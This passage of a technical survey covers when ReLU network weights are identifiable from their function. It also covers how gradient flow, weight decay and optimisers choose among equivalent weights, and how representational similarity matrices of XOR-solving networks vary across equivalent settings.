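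Suppose another two-neuron network matches all 24 outputs. It can bend at most twice along each line, so the six outputs on each line force its bends to occur at the same places as the original's. Its two breaklines must each cross all four lines to produce the eight bends. Each breakline therefore passes through four of the original crossing points. At least two of those points lie on the same original breakline, and two points determine a line, so the breaklines of the two networks coincide. The outputs along the lines then also determine the kinks and the affine remainder.

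This procedure determines the weights only as far as the function does, which under Stock and Gribonval's two conditions means up to order and scale. The construction therefore shows that, for networks with one output, those conditions also guarantee identifiability from a finite set of inputs, a question Stock and Gribonval had left open.

The limit on width is essential even when we can tailor the sample to the network. With three extra neurons, we can add to any function a narrow ridge, the counterpart of the one-input bump that can escape a search for bends:

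ReLU(u) − 2·ReLU(u − δ) + ReLU(u − 2δ), where u = n·x − o.

The ridge is zero outside a strip, which has width 2δ if n has length 1. We can always place a thin enough strip between the sample points, so no finite sample identifies a function among shallow networks of every width.

### Testing the sample one has

In practice, people often have to work with a given sample. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022), provide a test for whether such a sample makes a particular setting locally identifiable. It applies to ReLU networks of any depth and has three steps:

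1. For each hidden neuron, hold its largest outgoing weight fixed, which removes the freedom to rescale the neuron.
2. Compute how fast each output on the sample changes with each of the remaining weights and biases. Backpropagation, the usual method for computing derivatives during training, does this.
3. Arrange these derivatives in a matrix with one column for each remaining parameter, and find its rank, which is the number of independent columns. If the rank equals the number of columns, the setting is locally identifiable from the sample.

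We can apply the test to 2·ReLU(x + 3) with the sample −1, 0, 1. With the output weight fixed at 2, the free parameters are w, b and c, and the derivatives with respect to them are 2x, 2 and 1. The column for b is twice the column for c, so the rank is 2 instead of 3. Raising b by 0.1 and lowering c by 0.2 therefore changes none of the three outputs. If we replace the point −1 with −5, where the neuron is inactive, the derivatives at that point are 0, 0 and 1. The rank is then 3, and the setting is locally identifiable.

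When the rank falls short, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues compare it with the rank of a second matrix, which records the paths through the network that are active at each sample point. The setting is not locally identifiable if the ranks are equal, and the test is inconclusive if the second rank is larger. For a shallow network with one output, the two ranks are always equal, so the test is conclusive except in exceptional cases, such as a sample point lying exactly on a breakline. In deep networks, the second matrix has a column for every path, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues leave open how to compute its rank efficiently.

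The test also gives a minimum sample size, since the matrix needs at least as many rows as columns. The heat-capacity network, with 2,753 parameters and 64 hidden neurons, would need at least 2,689 sample points to pass. Passing would not rule out distant alternatives such as reversed copies.

### A second hidden layer sees only non-negative inputs

In a network with two hidden layers, the second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, which are never negative. The second layer therefore receives inputs only from a limited region, even if the network's own inputs can be anything. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of two neurons in the first hidden layer. The second-layer neuron ReLU(2y₁ + y₂ + 1) is active at every input, because both weights and the bias are positive. Its bias can change without affecting the network's function, as long as it stays non-negative and the output constant changes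 to compensate.

With two always-active neurons there is more freedom. Petzka and colleagues observed that one can mix such neurons by a matrix with positive entries. For example, start with the neurons p = ReLU(y₁) and q = ReLU(y₂), and replace them with

p′ = ReLU(2y₁ + y₂) and q′ = ReLU(y₁ + y₂).

Since y₁ and y₂ are never negative, none of the four ReLUs has any effect. So p′ = 2p + q and q′ = p + q, and solving for the original neurons gives p = p′ − q′ and q = 2q′ − p′. A network with the two outputs 3p + q and p + 2q can therefore compute them from the new neurons:

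3p + q = 2p′ − q′ and p + 2q = −p′ + 3q′.

At y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 2, the new neurons equal 4 and 3, and both outputs are 5 in either version. Each original second-layer neuron depends on one first-layer neuron and has only positive output weights, whereas each new neuron depends on both first-layer neurons and has one positive and one negative output weight. Any other invertible matrix with positive entries also works, so these networks form a continuous family, even after we remove the effect of rescaling.

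Gegenfurtner and colleagues calculate how large such families are. In a typical case, k always-active neurons give k² continuous freedoms beyond rescaling. Two such neurons give four, two from mixing and two from the biases. Always-active neurons can also let the other neurons in their layer be active on the opposite side, as in the one-input example with data between −1 and 1. If the layer has as many always-active neurons as inputs, and the network has at least that many outputs, every combination of active sides for the other neurons is possible. If the layer has fewer always-active neurons than inputs, and also fewer than outputs, only the original combination is possible.

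### Deeper networks: some settings are identifiable

Despite these freedoms, many deep networks have identifiable settings. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved an early result for ReLU networks in 2020. As Grillo and Montúfar summarise it, if an architecture (a choice of depth and layer widths) never becomes wider from input to output, and its input and hidden layers all have width at least two, then it has an open set of settings that are identifiable among generic settings. "Open" means that a small enough change to the weights of any setting in the set gives another setting in the set.

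Phuong and Lampert used a condition called transparency, which a layer meets if every input activates at least one of its neurons. If all the neurons in a later layer were inactive over some region, the output would be constant there and would not show any bends that earlier layers had produced.

The more general theorem of Grillo and Montúfar drops the restriction on how the widths change and compares each setting with all others, including the non-generic ones. The "most" in their title, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, refers to architectures. Most settings of a given architecture may still not be identifiable, since an open set of identifiable settings can occupy a small share of the parameter space.

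They also prove that a deep network can be minimal without being identifiable, and that this can happen on an open set of parameter settings. Unlike shallow networks with one output, deeper networks can do this without a coincidence such as arrows that cancel exactly. For instance, take the mixing example with y₁ = ReLU(x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₂) and a bias of 1 on each of the mixed neurons p′ and q′. Both hidden layers need two neurons, because the function depends on both inputs and its two outputs vary independently. The second-layer neurons are always active and stay active after any small change to their weights and biases, so they can still be mixed.

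### Reading identifiability from signs

For networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues (2026) go further and determine which generic settings are identifiable. Their title calls these "three-layer" networks because it counts the output layer. The result applies when the first hidden layer has at least two neurons and no more neurons than the network has inputs. A generic setting then fails to be identifiable exactly when the second hidden layer meets at least one of these conditions:

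- Some neuron has only negative input weights and a negative bias, so it is always silent.
- Some neuron has only positive input weights and a positive bias, so it is always active.
- Every neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, negative weights from all the others, and a negative bias.

In the last case, the second hidden layer hides a breakline of the first. Take the single second-layer neuron

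ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1).

The first-layer neuron ReLU(x₁) has its breakline at x₁ = 0, but the second-layer neuron is silent until x₁ exceeds 1. Nothing in the output bends at x₁ = 0, so the breakline can move if the second-layer bias compensates:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 2) − ReLU(x₂) − 3).

Both networks give 2 at (4, 1) and 0 at (−1, 0), although the breakline is now at x₁ = −2. In general, we can replace x₁ with x₁ + t and the bias −1 with −1 − t for any t ≥ −1.

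When the second hidden layer has only one neuron, a hidden breakline also makes a kind of reversal possible:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1).

This is still the same function, and it gives 3 at (4, −1), as the original does. The neuron that depended on x₂ is now active on the other side. The other first-layer neuron absorbs the linear term left by this reversal, which changes its input weights from (1, 0) to (1, −1). In a generic network with two or more second-layer neurons, a hidden breakline can still move, but its direction is fixed.

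The three conditions involve only signs, so we can count how often they occur. If both hidden layers have two neurons, the second layer has four input weights and two biases, which gives 64 sign patterns. Of these, 34 meet none of the conditions, so about 53% of the settings within any given distance of zero are identifiable. With ten neurons in each hidden layer and at least ten inputs, the share is about 99%. The characterisation also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two generic settings compute the same function.

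When the first hidden layer is wider than the input, the signs of a second-layer neuron's weights are no longer enough to tell whether it always passes its input through unchanged. With one input, let y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(x − 1). The difference y₁ − y₂ rises from 0 to 1 as x increases, so it is never negative. The second-layer neuron ReLU(y₁ − y₂) therefore always passes its input through unchanged, even though one of its weights is negative. The outputs of a first layer this wide cover only part of the non-negative region, and one has to know which part.

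Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that in some networks with three hidden layers, the first and second hidden layers are identifiable as a pair, and so are the second and third, but all three together are not. When we examine the second and third layers as a pair, we allow the second layer to receive any input, but in the full network it receives only what the first layer can produce.

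## Which equivalent weights training reaches

Weight settings that give the same outputs fit the data equally well, but training may still favour some over others because it starts from particular weights and changes them by a particular rule. The easiest rule to analyse is gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously in the direction that reduces the loss (the error on the training data) fastest. Gradient descent, which moves in separate steps, approaches gradient flow as the steps shrink.

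### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

Positive rescaling by a factor only slightly above 1 moves a neuron's weights in the direction (w, b, −v). The outputs stay the same along this direction, so the loss does too, and its gradient must be perpendicular to it. If g_w, g_b and g_v are the derivatives of the loss with respect to w, b and v, then

w·g_w + b·g_b − v·g_v = 0.

Under gradient flow, w, b and v change at the rates −g_w, −g_b and −g_v. Therefore

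d/dt (|w|² + b² − v²) = −2(w·g_w + b·g_b − v·g_v) = 0.

Each neuron keeps its initial value of |w|² + b² − v², which we can call its *imbalance*, whatever the training data.

The imbalance determines the neuron's scale. Suppose training turns a neuron into 6·ReLU(x − 2). Its weights must be w = s, b = −2s and v = 6/s for some positive s, which gives an imbalance of 5s² − 36/s². A neuron that started with an imbalance of 41 ends with s = 3, as 2·ReLU(3x − 6). One that started with −31 ends with s = 1. Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, prove more generally that if a neuron's input and output weights are non-zero, each value of the imbalance belongs to exactly one rescaled copy of the neuron.

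Suppose a single neuron without a bias, v·ReLU(wx), is trained to output 35x at some positive inputs. One run starts with w = 5 and v = 1, the other with w = 1 and v = 5, so both start as 5·ReLU(x) and both end as 35·ReLU(x). The first run, where w² − v² = 24 throughout, ends at w = 7, v = 5. The second, where w² − v² = −24, ends at w = 5, v = 7. Their outputs agree throughout training because the rate at which the slope wv changes depends on the weights only through w² + v², which is the same in both runs. The weights therefore cannot be determined even from a complete record of the outputs during training.

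So the scale of trained weights does carry information that the function lacks, but it is information about where training started.

The imbalances are the only independent quantities that gradient flow conserves for every data set. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, credit this result for shallow ReLU networks to Marcotte and colleagues. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) extends it to ReLU networks with any feedforward wiring. Reversal changes only the signs of w and b, so two networks that differ by a reversal have the same imbalances.

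### Output signs that cannot change

Suppose a neuron's imbalance, |w|² + b² − v², starts out negative, say −3. Then v² = |w|² + b² + 3 throughout training, so v² never falls below 3. Since v cannot pass through zero, it never changes sign.

This can decide whether training succeeds. For example, suppose the earlier one-neuron network v·ReLU(wx) is trained to output −x at positive inputs. The starting points w = 1, v = 2 and w = 2, v = 1 both compute 2·ReLU(x).

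If training starts at w = 1 and v = 2, the imbalance is −3. Both weights fall, but w reaches zero while v is still √3, about 1.73. The neuron then outputs zero on all the data, and training stops.

If training starts from w = 2, v = 1, the imbalance is 3, so w can't fall below √3. This time v passes through zero, and training ends at w ≈ 1.82, v ≈ −0.55, which computes −ReLU(x) exactly. Some equivalent weights are therefore better starting points than others.

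Nurisso and colleagues show that, in a whole network with one output and at least two inputs, the settings with given imbalances fall into 2ᵏ disconnected pieces, one for each pattern of frozen signs. Here k is the number of neurons with negative imbalance. Many of the pieces represent the same functions, because we can reorder neurons and then rescale them back to the required imbalances. The functions a piece represents depend only on how many of its frozen signs are positive, so there are k + 1 distinct cases. Gradient flow cannot reach a setting that fits the data if all such settings have a different number of positive frozen signs from the starting point.

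In one experiment, two hidden neurons without biases had to learn −(x₁ + x₂) on the unit square. When both neurons started with positive output weights and an imbalance of −0.1, the network's output could never be negative, so its mean squared error could not fall below 7/6. When one neuron had an imbalance of +0.1 instead, its output weight changed sign and the network learned the function.

A second experiment, on a breast cancer data set, is harder to interpret. With nine hidden neurons, the average test loss over 100 random starts was 0.27 when all the neurons had positive imbalance and 0.69 when none did, the same loss as a classifier that gives every case a probability of one half. The loss was still 0.69 with 256 neurons, none with positive imbalance. If the output signs were random, about half of those neurons would have had each sign, so frozen signs are unlikely to be the whole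 explanation. Slow training from small input weights may have contributed.

Under Kaiming initialisation, a common way of drawing random starting weights, the formula of Nurisso and colleagues gives about a 60% chance that a network with two inputs and ten neurons starts with at least one frozen neuron. On average, fewer than one in ten neurons is frozen, and the others can still adapt. With many inputs, |w|² is almost always larger than v², so frozen neurons are very rare. A network with several outputs has no frozen neurons, because one output weight can pass through zero while another grows to compensate.

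The active side has more freedom. With one input and a bias, w can pass through zero while b stays positive. The breakline then moves off to infinity in one direction and returns from the other, and the neuron is now active on the opposite side of it.

### What weight decay prefers

Suppose weight decay, the penalty on squared weights, covers input and output weights but not biases. One neuron then costs

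|w|² + v² = (|w| − |v|)² + 2|w||v|.

The term 2|w||v| is twice the absolute value of the neuron's kink, which rescaling cannot change. The copy with the smallest w² + v² therefore has |w| = |v|. For 2·ReLU(3x − 6), w² + v² is 9 + 4 = 13, and rescaling to √6·ReLU(√6·x − 2√6) lowers it to 6 + 6 = 12.

After every neuron has rescaled in this way, the cost of the network is twice the sum of the neurons' absolute kinks. This lets us compare the equivalent networks with redundant neurons or opposite pairs:

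| Function | Network | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2·ReLU(x) | 2·ReLU(x) | 4 |
| | 1.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(x) | 4 |
| | 3·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | 8 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5x | 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) | 4 |
| | ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 1) + 0.5·ReLU(1 − x) − 0.5 | 4 |
| | 1.5·ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1 | 6 |
| | ReLU(−x) + 1.5·ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5·ReLU(1 − x) + 0.5 | 6 |

The kinks of neurons on the same breakline must add up to the function's kink there, so if one neuron has the opposite sign, the others need larger kinks to compensate. Weight decay removes such neurons where possible. Splitting a kink into parts of the same sign doesn't change the weight-decay penalty, and two of the three-neuron networks remain tied. If the network has a fourth neuron, every weighted average of those two also has a penalty of 4.

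Weight decay can also determine the neurons' input directions. For ReLU(x₁) + x₂, a network whose cancelling pair depends on x₂ alone has a penalty of 2(1 + 1 + 1) = 6. If ReLU(−x₁) replaces ReLU(x₁) and the pair depends on x₁ + x₂, the pair's kinks have size √2 and the penalty is about 7.7. Weight decay therefore favors the pair that depends on x₂ alone, but the position of that pair's breakline doesn't affect the penalty.

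The penalty is the same for two networks that differ by a reversal, because |w| and v are the same in both. For example, it is 4 for both versions of the valley. Penalising hidden biases makes no difference, because reversal only changes their signs. The penalties differ only if they include the output constant, which is 0 in the silent version and −1 in the active one.

Penalising the hidden biases also makes a neuron's penalty depend on how far from zero it bends. With one input, a neuron that bends at x = β has b = −wβ, so its lowest possible penalty rises from 2|kink| to 2|kink|·√(1 + β²). For example, the two networks from earlier both compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) + 100x, one with two large neurons at x = 0 and the other with two at x = 1. Both have a penalty of 404 if biases are free. If biases are penalised, the network with its large neurons at 0 has a penalty of about 405, and the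 one with them at 1 has a penalty of about 571. This preference would switch if we moved the zero of the x-axis to the other bend.

Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, prove the corresponding formula for any function of one input, in networks with an unpenalised linear term. They then ask which function fits a data set exactly at the lowest cost. Suppose no data point lies between 1 and 3. Then

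ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 3) and 2·ReLU(x − 2)

agree on all the data. With free biases they also cost the same, 4. With penalised biases the costs are about 9.15 and 8.94, so the single bend wins.

When the biases are penalised, the function with the smallest penalty for n data points is unique and has at most n − 1 bends. When they are not, some functions with infinitely many bends also reach the smallest penalty. Penalising the biases does not make the weights unique. Any single neuron can still be reversed without changing the penalty, because the unpenalised linear term absorbs the difference.

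These comparisons concern the weights with the lowest penalty, which training may not reach. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* how a neuron's imbalance changes under gradient flow. If decay shrinks all of the neuron's weights and its bias at rate λ, the imbalance at time t is exactly e^(−2λt) times its initial value. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves more generally that every quantity conserved with weight decay corresponds to one conserved without it.

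Weight decay thus gradually erases information about the initial scale. A frozen output sign stays frozen, however, because a negative imbalance remains negative as it shrinks.

### How breaklines and kinks move

Equivalent settings can also send a network towards different functions, because their breaklines move at different speeds. With one input and squared error, let S be the sum of the errors (target minus output) over the data points where a neuron is active, and let T be the sum of the same errors multiplied by x. With a factor of one half in the loss, gradient flow changes w at rate vT and b at rate vS. The breakline β = −b/w therefore moves at the rate

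−(v/w)(S + βT).

Equivalent settings have the same errors and β, but their v/w differs. It is 2/3 for 2·ReLU(3x − 6) and 6 for 6·ReLU(x − 2), so the breakline initially moves nine times as fast in the second setting.

Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020), in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, study the effect of initial scale. They set all output weights to zero and multiply the initial input weights and biases by a number α, so the network initially computes the zero function for every α.

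As α grows without limit, the breaklines stop moving and training only adjusts the kinks. If training fits the data exactly, it reaches the fit with the smallest sum of squared kinks. With very many evenly spaced breaklines, this fit is a natural cubic spline, the smooth curve through the data with the least total squared curvature.

When α is small, the breaklines move a lot and tend to cluster at data points. This happens because, with the other neurons held fixed, the loss as a function of one breakline's position on the x-axis follows one parabola up to a data point and a different one beyond it. If the loss falls towards the data point from both sides, the breakline settles there. If it falls away on both sides, the data point repels the breakline, and if it falls in the same direction on both sides, the breakline passes through. These conditions change as training changes the other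 neurons, so a cluster can stay at a data point for some time and then move on or split in two.

The scale α does not change the initial function, but it strongly influences which function training reaches. In experiments with 1,000 hidden neurons and random data, the function trained at α = 3 differed on average by 0.03 from straight lines between the data points and by 0.12 from a cubic spline. At α = 100, it differed by 0.16 from the straight lines and by 0.03 from the spline.

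The positions of breaklines after training also depend on where they started. Standard random weights put most of them near zero, and Sahs and colleagues found that they couldn't move very far, so the networks fitted a sine wave poorly away from zero. Spreading the initial breaklines evenly over the data reduced the average test loss from 4.1 to 2.3, although results varied widely between runs.

### Do neurons gather on shared breaklines?

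The network in the main experiment of Xu and colleagues had 200 neurons, far more than its task required. They used four data points from

0.2·ReLU(x − 1/3) + 0.2·ReLU(−x − 1/3),

a wide, shallow valley with two breaklines. The initial weights were large, and weight decay covered the biases. The network had no output constant.

The network fitted the data within a few hundred steps, while its neurons still pointed in widely different directions. A neuron's direction here means the direction of the pair (w, b), which fixes both its breakline and its active side. The neurons' kinks then shrank until about step 16,000. The directions closed up into tight groups only after that, and by step 80,000 every neuron that was active on any data point belonged to a group. Two groups dominated. A weaker third had input weights near zero and positive biases, so it contributed an almost constant amount.

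Weight decay shrinks w and b in proportion, so it turns a neuron only indirectly, through the network's errors. Decay keeps pulling the outputs towards zero, so the network never fits the data exactly, and the small remaining errors push neurons towards particular directions. Xu and colleagues prove that only finitely many such directions exist at any moment. Neurons with positive output weights move towards directions where the network's output is too low, and those with negative output weights move towards directions where it is too high. A group therefore contains neurons of one output sign, which agrees with the penalty comparison. For example, 1.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(x) can persist, but 3·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) should not.

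Without weight decay, training from the same large initial weights still fitted the data, but the neurons did not gather into groups. Small initial weights without decay produced two dominant groups, though fitting took longer and some weak neurons remained scattered. Neurons that output zero on all four data points never changed direction, and decay only shrank their weights.

A group does not necessarily correspond to a breakline of the target. In further experiments with three-breakline targets, Xu and colleagues found more groups than breaklines, and their theory does not show that the groups' directions match those of the breaklines. Their proof that groups tighten assumes that the neurons are exactly balanced and already lie near a favoured direction that moves slowly.

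### Finite steps and adaptive optimisers

Conservation of the imbalance is exact only for gradient flow. In one step of gradient descent with step size η, the terms proportional to η cancel as before, but the imbalance still changes by

η²(|g_w|² + g_b² − g_v²).

For the neuron that started at w = 1, v = 2 and was trained to fit −x on a single data point at x = 1, the gradient of half the squared error is 6 for w and 3 for v. A step of size 0.1 leads to w = 0.4, v = 1.7, and the imbalance w² − v² rises from −3 to −2.73. Smaller steps reduce the total drift. In the unit-square experiment, Nurisso and colleagues used a step size of 0.01, and the imbalances changed by less than 1% during training. A large enough step can also change the sign of v by carrying it past zero.

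At larger step sizes, gradient descent often reaches the *edge of stability*, where the loss curves too sharply for the step size and the weights oscillate. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis analyse the average path through these oscillations. In a model with two weights u and v whose product must equal y, they show that the oscillations push u² − v² towards zero. The oscillations may stop before u² − v² reaches zero. At a stable solution, |u² − v²| is at most 2√(1/η² − y²), where η is the step size, or about 3.5 for y = 1 and η = 0.5. For shallow ReLU networks, they derive a formula for the drift but do not determine how many of the conserved quantities survive.

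Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which imbalance fell exponentially at large learning rates. They also cite a proof that the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, favours balanced solutions.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam adjust the step for each weight separately, so the cancellation fails even for very small steps. Consider a simplified version that uses only the sign of each derivative. Starting from w = 1, v = 2, it lowers both weights at the same speed until w = 0 and v = 1. The imbalance has risen from −3 to −1, but the output weight v is still positive and the neuron outputs zero, as before. Starting from w = 2, v = 1, the simplified optimiser learns −ReLU(x), but it ends at w ≈ 1.62, v ≈ −0.62, whereas gradient flow ends at w ≈ 1.82, v ≈ −0.55. The scale of a trained neuron therefore depends on the optimiser as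 well as the starting point.

Some effects carry over to adaptive optimisers. Sahs et al. used Adam to compare initial scales, so scale influences the final function outside gradient flow too. Xu et al. trained a small transformer with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and found that rows of its attention weights aligned when decay was on, though they have no theory for that case.

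## ReLU networks that solve XOR: one function, different hidden activity

Researchers who compare two networks, or a network and a brain, often look at the activity of hidden neurons instead of the weights. This activity also differs between weight settings that compute the same function. Rescaling makes a neuron respond more or less strongly, and reversal changes which inputs activate it. Theiss and colleagues work out how much a shallow network's function restricts its hidden activity, using networks that solve XOR as their example.

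XOR ("exclusive or") is the task of telling whether two inputs differ. Here each input is −1 or 1, and the network should give a high output if they differ and a low one if they match. No straight line separates the two cases, so the network needs a hidden layer, but two ReLU neurons are enough.

Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 two-neuron networks from random starting weights, and 296 of them reached a loss below 10⁻¹². After removing differences of order and scale, they found that the 296 fell into six groups. With u = x₂ − x₁ and s = x₁ + x₂, a tidy version of each group is:

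| Family | Network | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) − 1 | 83 |
| Diagonal | 2·ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + 2) + 1 | 32 |
| Diagonal | 2·ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−u + 2) + 1 | 25 |
| Anti-diagonal | −ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) + 1 | 88 |
| Anti-diagonal | ReLU(s + 2) − 2·ReLU(s) − 1 | 34 |
| Anti-diagonal | ReLU(−s + 2) − 2·ReLU(−s) − 1 | 34 |

All six networks output 1 when the inputs' signs differ and −1 when they agree. The two families compute different functions, since at (0, 0) the diagonal networks output −1 and the anti-diagonal ones output 1. Within a family, the three functions agree on the square whose corners are the four inputs and differ only outside it.

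### The similarity matrix by hand

A *representational similarity matrix* is a table with one row and one column for each input. The entry for two inputs is the inner product of their hidden responses, found by multiplying each neuron's responses to the two inputs and adding up the products.

Take the network 2·ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + 2) + 1, the "u-network" below, and call the inputs A = (−1, −1), B = (1, −1), C = (−1, 1) and D = (1, 1). The values of u are 0, −2, 2 and 0, so the hidden responses are (0, 2), (0, 0), (2, 4) and (0, 2). The entry for A and C is 0 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 8, and the full matrix is:

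| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

This calculation doesn't use the output weights. The network gives B and C the same output even though their hidden responses don't overlap, while A and D have identical hidden responses.

Researchers usually compare two networks by correlating their entries for pairs of different inputs, of which there are six here. The correlation between the u-network and the anti-diagonal network ReLU(s + 2) − 2·ReLU(s) − 1, the "s-network", is −0.03.

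Adding a third neuron, ReLU(s + 2), to the u-network with an output weight of zero leaves the function unchanged. It does change the matrix, because the new neuron outputs 0, 2, 2 and 4 for the four inputs. Multiplying the neuron's input weights and bias by 3 changes the matrix again, but not the function, because the output weight is still zero.

| Network | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D | Correlation with u-network | Correlation with s-network |
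|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u-network | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | −0.03 |
| with ReLU(s + 2) added | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| with ReLU(3s + 6) instead | 0 | 8 | 4 | 36 | 72 | 80 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| s-network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | −0.03 | 1 |

The network with ReLU(3s + 6) computes exactly the same function as the u-network, but their matrices are almost uncorrelated. The ReLU(3s + 6) network's matrix is almost perfectly correlated with the s-network's, even though those two networks compute different functions. Theiss and colleagues call this pattern a double dissociation.

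The measure can also fail for the tidy networks, which have no spare neurons. The u-network and its mirror image, 2·ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−u + 2) + 1, compute the same function on the whole square, but the correlation between their matrices is −0.66. For the most common solution in each family, every pair of different inputs has an inner product of zero, so the correlation is undefined. These two types account for 171 of the 296 successful runs.

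### Three operations and two kinds of feature

A *feature*, in this work, is the list of one neuron's responses to the chosen inputs. Theiss and colleagues prove that all the familiar ways of changing a network's weights without changing its function affect the features through only three operations and their inverses:

- **Scaling** multiplies a feature by a number, as positive rescaling does.
- **Duplication** repeats a feature, as when one neuron becomes several copies.
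- **Addition** brings in a new feature, for example from a neuron with zero output weight or from an opposite pair.

Reversal combines additions and removals. One adds the reversed neurons and neurons that cancel the original ones, then removes both the originals and the neurons that cancel them.

Theiss and colleagues' criterion for when such changes connect two ReLU networks is close to the absolute-value form of a network. For each breakline, the sum of v times the length of the vector (w, b) over all neurons on that breakline, whichever side they are active on, must be the same in both networks. The remaining affine part must also match. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their list of changes covers every way two networks can be equivalent. For shallow ReLU networks it does, because each function has only one absolute-value form, so equivalent networks always meet the criterion.

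A breakline is *essential* if its total is not zero. The function then bends there, so every equivalent network needs a neuron on that breakline. The features of a minimal tanh network appear in every equivalent network, apart from changes in scale and sign, but reversal can replace the features of a ReLU network.

The similarity matrix is a sum over neurons, so it splits into an essential part, from neurons on essential breaklines, and an auxiliary part, from all the others. In the u-network with ReLU(3s + 6), the essential part has entries 0, 8, 4, 0, 0, 8 and the auxiliary part has entries 0, 0, 0, 36, 72, 72. Rescaling can give each feature any positive weight in the sum, so it can make the auxiliary part much larger than the essential part, even though the auxiliary part has no effect on the output.

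### How spare neurons widen the range

With two neurons, the only networks equivalent to the u-network are reordered and rescaled copies of it. Rescaling ReLU(u) changes only the entry for C with itself, and rescaling ReLU(u + 2) multiplies the other entries by a common factor. All these copies therefore have the same correlation with the s-network, −0.03. With three neurons, the correlation can be as close to 1 as we like.

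Theiss and colleagues prove that this happens in general. For a given function and reference matrix, the range of possible correlations grows with every added neuron until it reaches a limit. This limit depends on the activation function, the inputs and the reference, but not on the function the network computes. If the reference comes from another ReLU network with L neurons, L spare neurons are enough to bring the correlation arbitrarily close to 1, because they can copy the other network's hidden neurons, scaled up and with output weights of zero.

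The reference could also come from a brain recording. If the inputs are *affinely independent*, meaning that none is a weighted average of the others (even with negative weights allowed), the correlation with any reference can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For P inputs, this takes at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 spare neurons, or 44 for ten inputs. A typical set of images meets the condition if the number of images is no more than the number of pixels per image plus one.

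The four XOR inputs are not affinely independent, because A + D = B + C. Such relations can rule out some similarity matrices. Theiss and colleagues give the example of the inputs −1, 0 and 1. Any ReLU neuron active at both −1 and 1 is also active at 0, where its response is the average of its responses at −1 and 1. The similarity between −1 and 1 therefore cannot exceed the average of the other two similarities, however many neurons the network has.

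### When the smallest weights fix the matrix

The ambiguity shrinks if we consider only the equivalent networks with the smallest weights. Theiss and colleagues fix the output constant and the number of neurons, and minimise the sum of |w|² + b² + v² over the hidden neurons. For networks with one output, their theorem has two conditions:

1. One can divide each essential breakline's total between its two active sides, with no share of the opposite sign, so that the neurons reproduce the function's affine part. The network must also be wide enough, since a breakline with both sides in use needs two neurons.
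2. The vectors (w, b) that describe the essential breaklines are linearly independent.

Under the first condition, the smallest possible sum is twice the sum of the absolute totals. In every network that reaches this minimum, the auxiliary part of the matrix is zero and each essential breakline contributes in proportion to its total, so breaklines with a larger effect on the function also have a larger effect on the matrix. If the second condition also holds, every network that reaches the minimum has the same matrix, and adding neurons does not change it.

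A network with a single neuron on each breakline and no neurons with all-zero input weights always meets the first condition, because the sides on which its neurons are active provide the division. The function ReLU(x₁) + x₂ does not meet this condition, and it needs a cancelling pair away from its only breakline.

The second condition is more restrictive. With d inputs and one output, at most d + 1 breaklines can satisfy it, so a function of one input can have only two. The limit is higher with several outputs, because the theorem then uses matrices built from the output weights and (w, b), and the maximum number of independent matrices is (d + 1) times the number of outputs.

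The function can still determine the matrix even when the second condition fails. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) has one more breakline than the condition allows, but its slope at the far right is 3. Since the slope changes by 1 at each breakline, all three neurons must be active to the right of their breaklines.

### Reversal and the output constant

Reversing neurons leaves the sizes of their weights unchanged, so the smallest-weight rule cannot distinguish two versions of a network that differ by such a reversal. The theorem can therefore hold only if its conditions exclude networks with such versions. They do when the output constant is fixed, because the vectors v(w, b) of the reversed neurons must then sum to zero and so are not linearly independent.

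Theiss and colleagues give an example of such an excluded network, a tent-shaped function:

ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(−x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(1 − x).

The vectors v(w, b) are (1, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, −1), which sum to zero. After suitable rescaling, both versions have the smallest possible sum, 4 + 4√2, or about 9.7. With three to five neurons, the smallest-weight networks have two different matrices whenever the inputs include a number above 1. With six or more neurons, they have a continuous range of matrices.

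Training normally adjusts the output constant too, and the theorem's conditions do not exclude reversals that change it. The valley, ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1), meets both conditions because (−1, 0) and (1, −1) are linearly independent. Its reversed version, ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1, has hidden weights of the same size but a different matrix. The inner product of the hidden activities at inputs −1 and 0.5 is zero in the first version and positive in the second.

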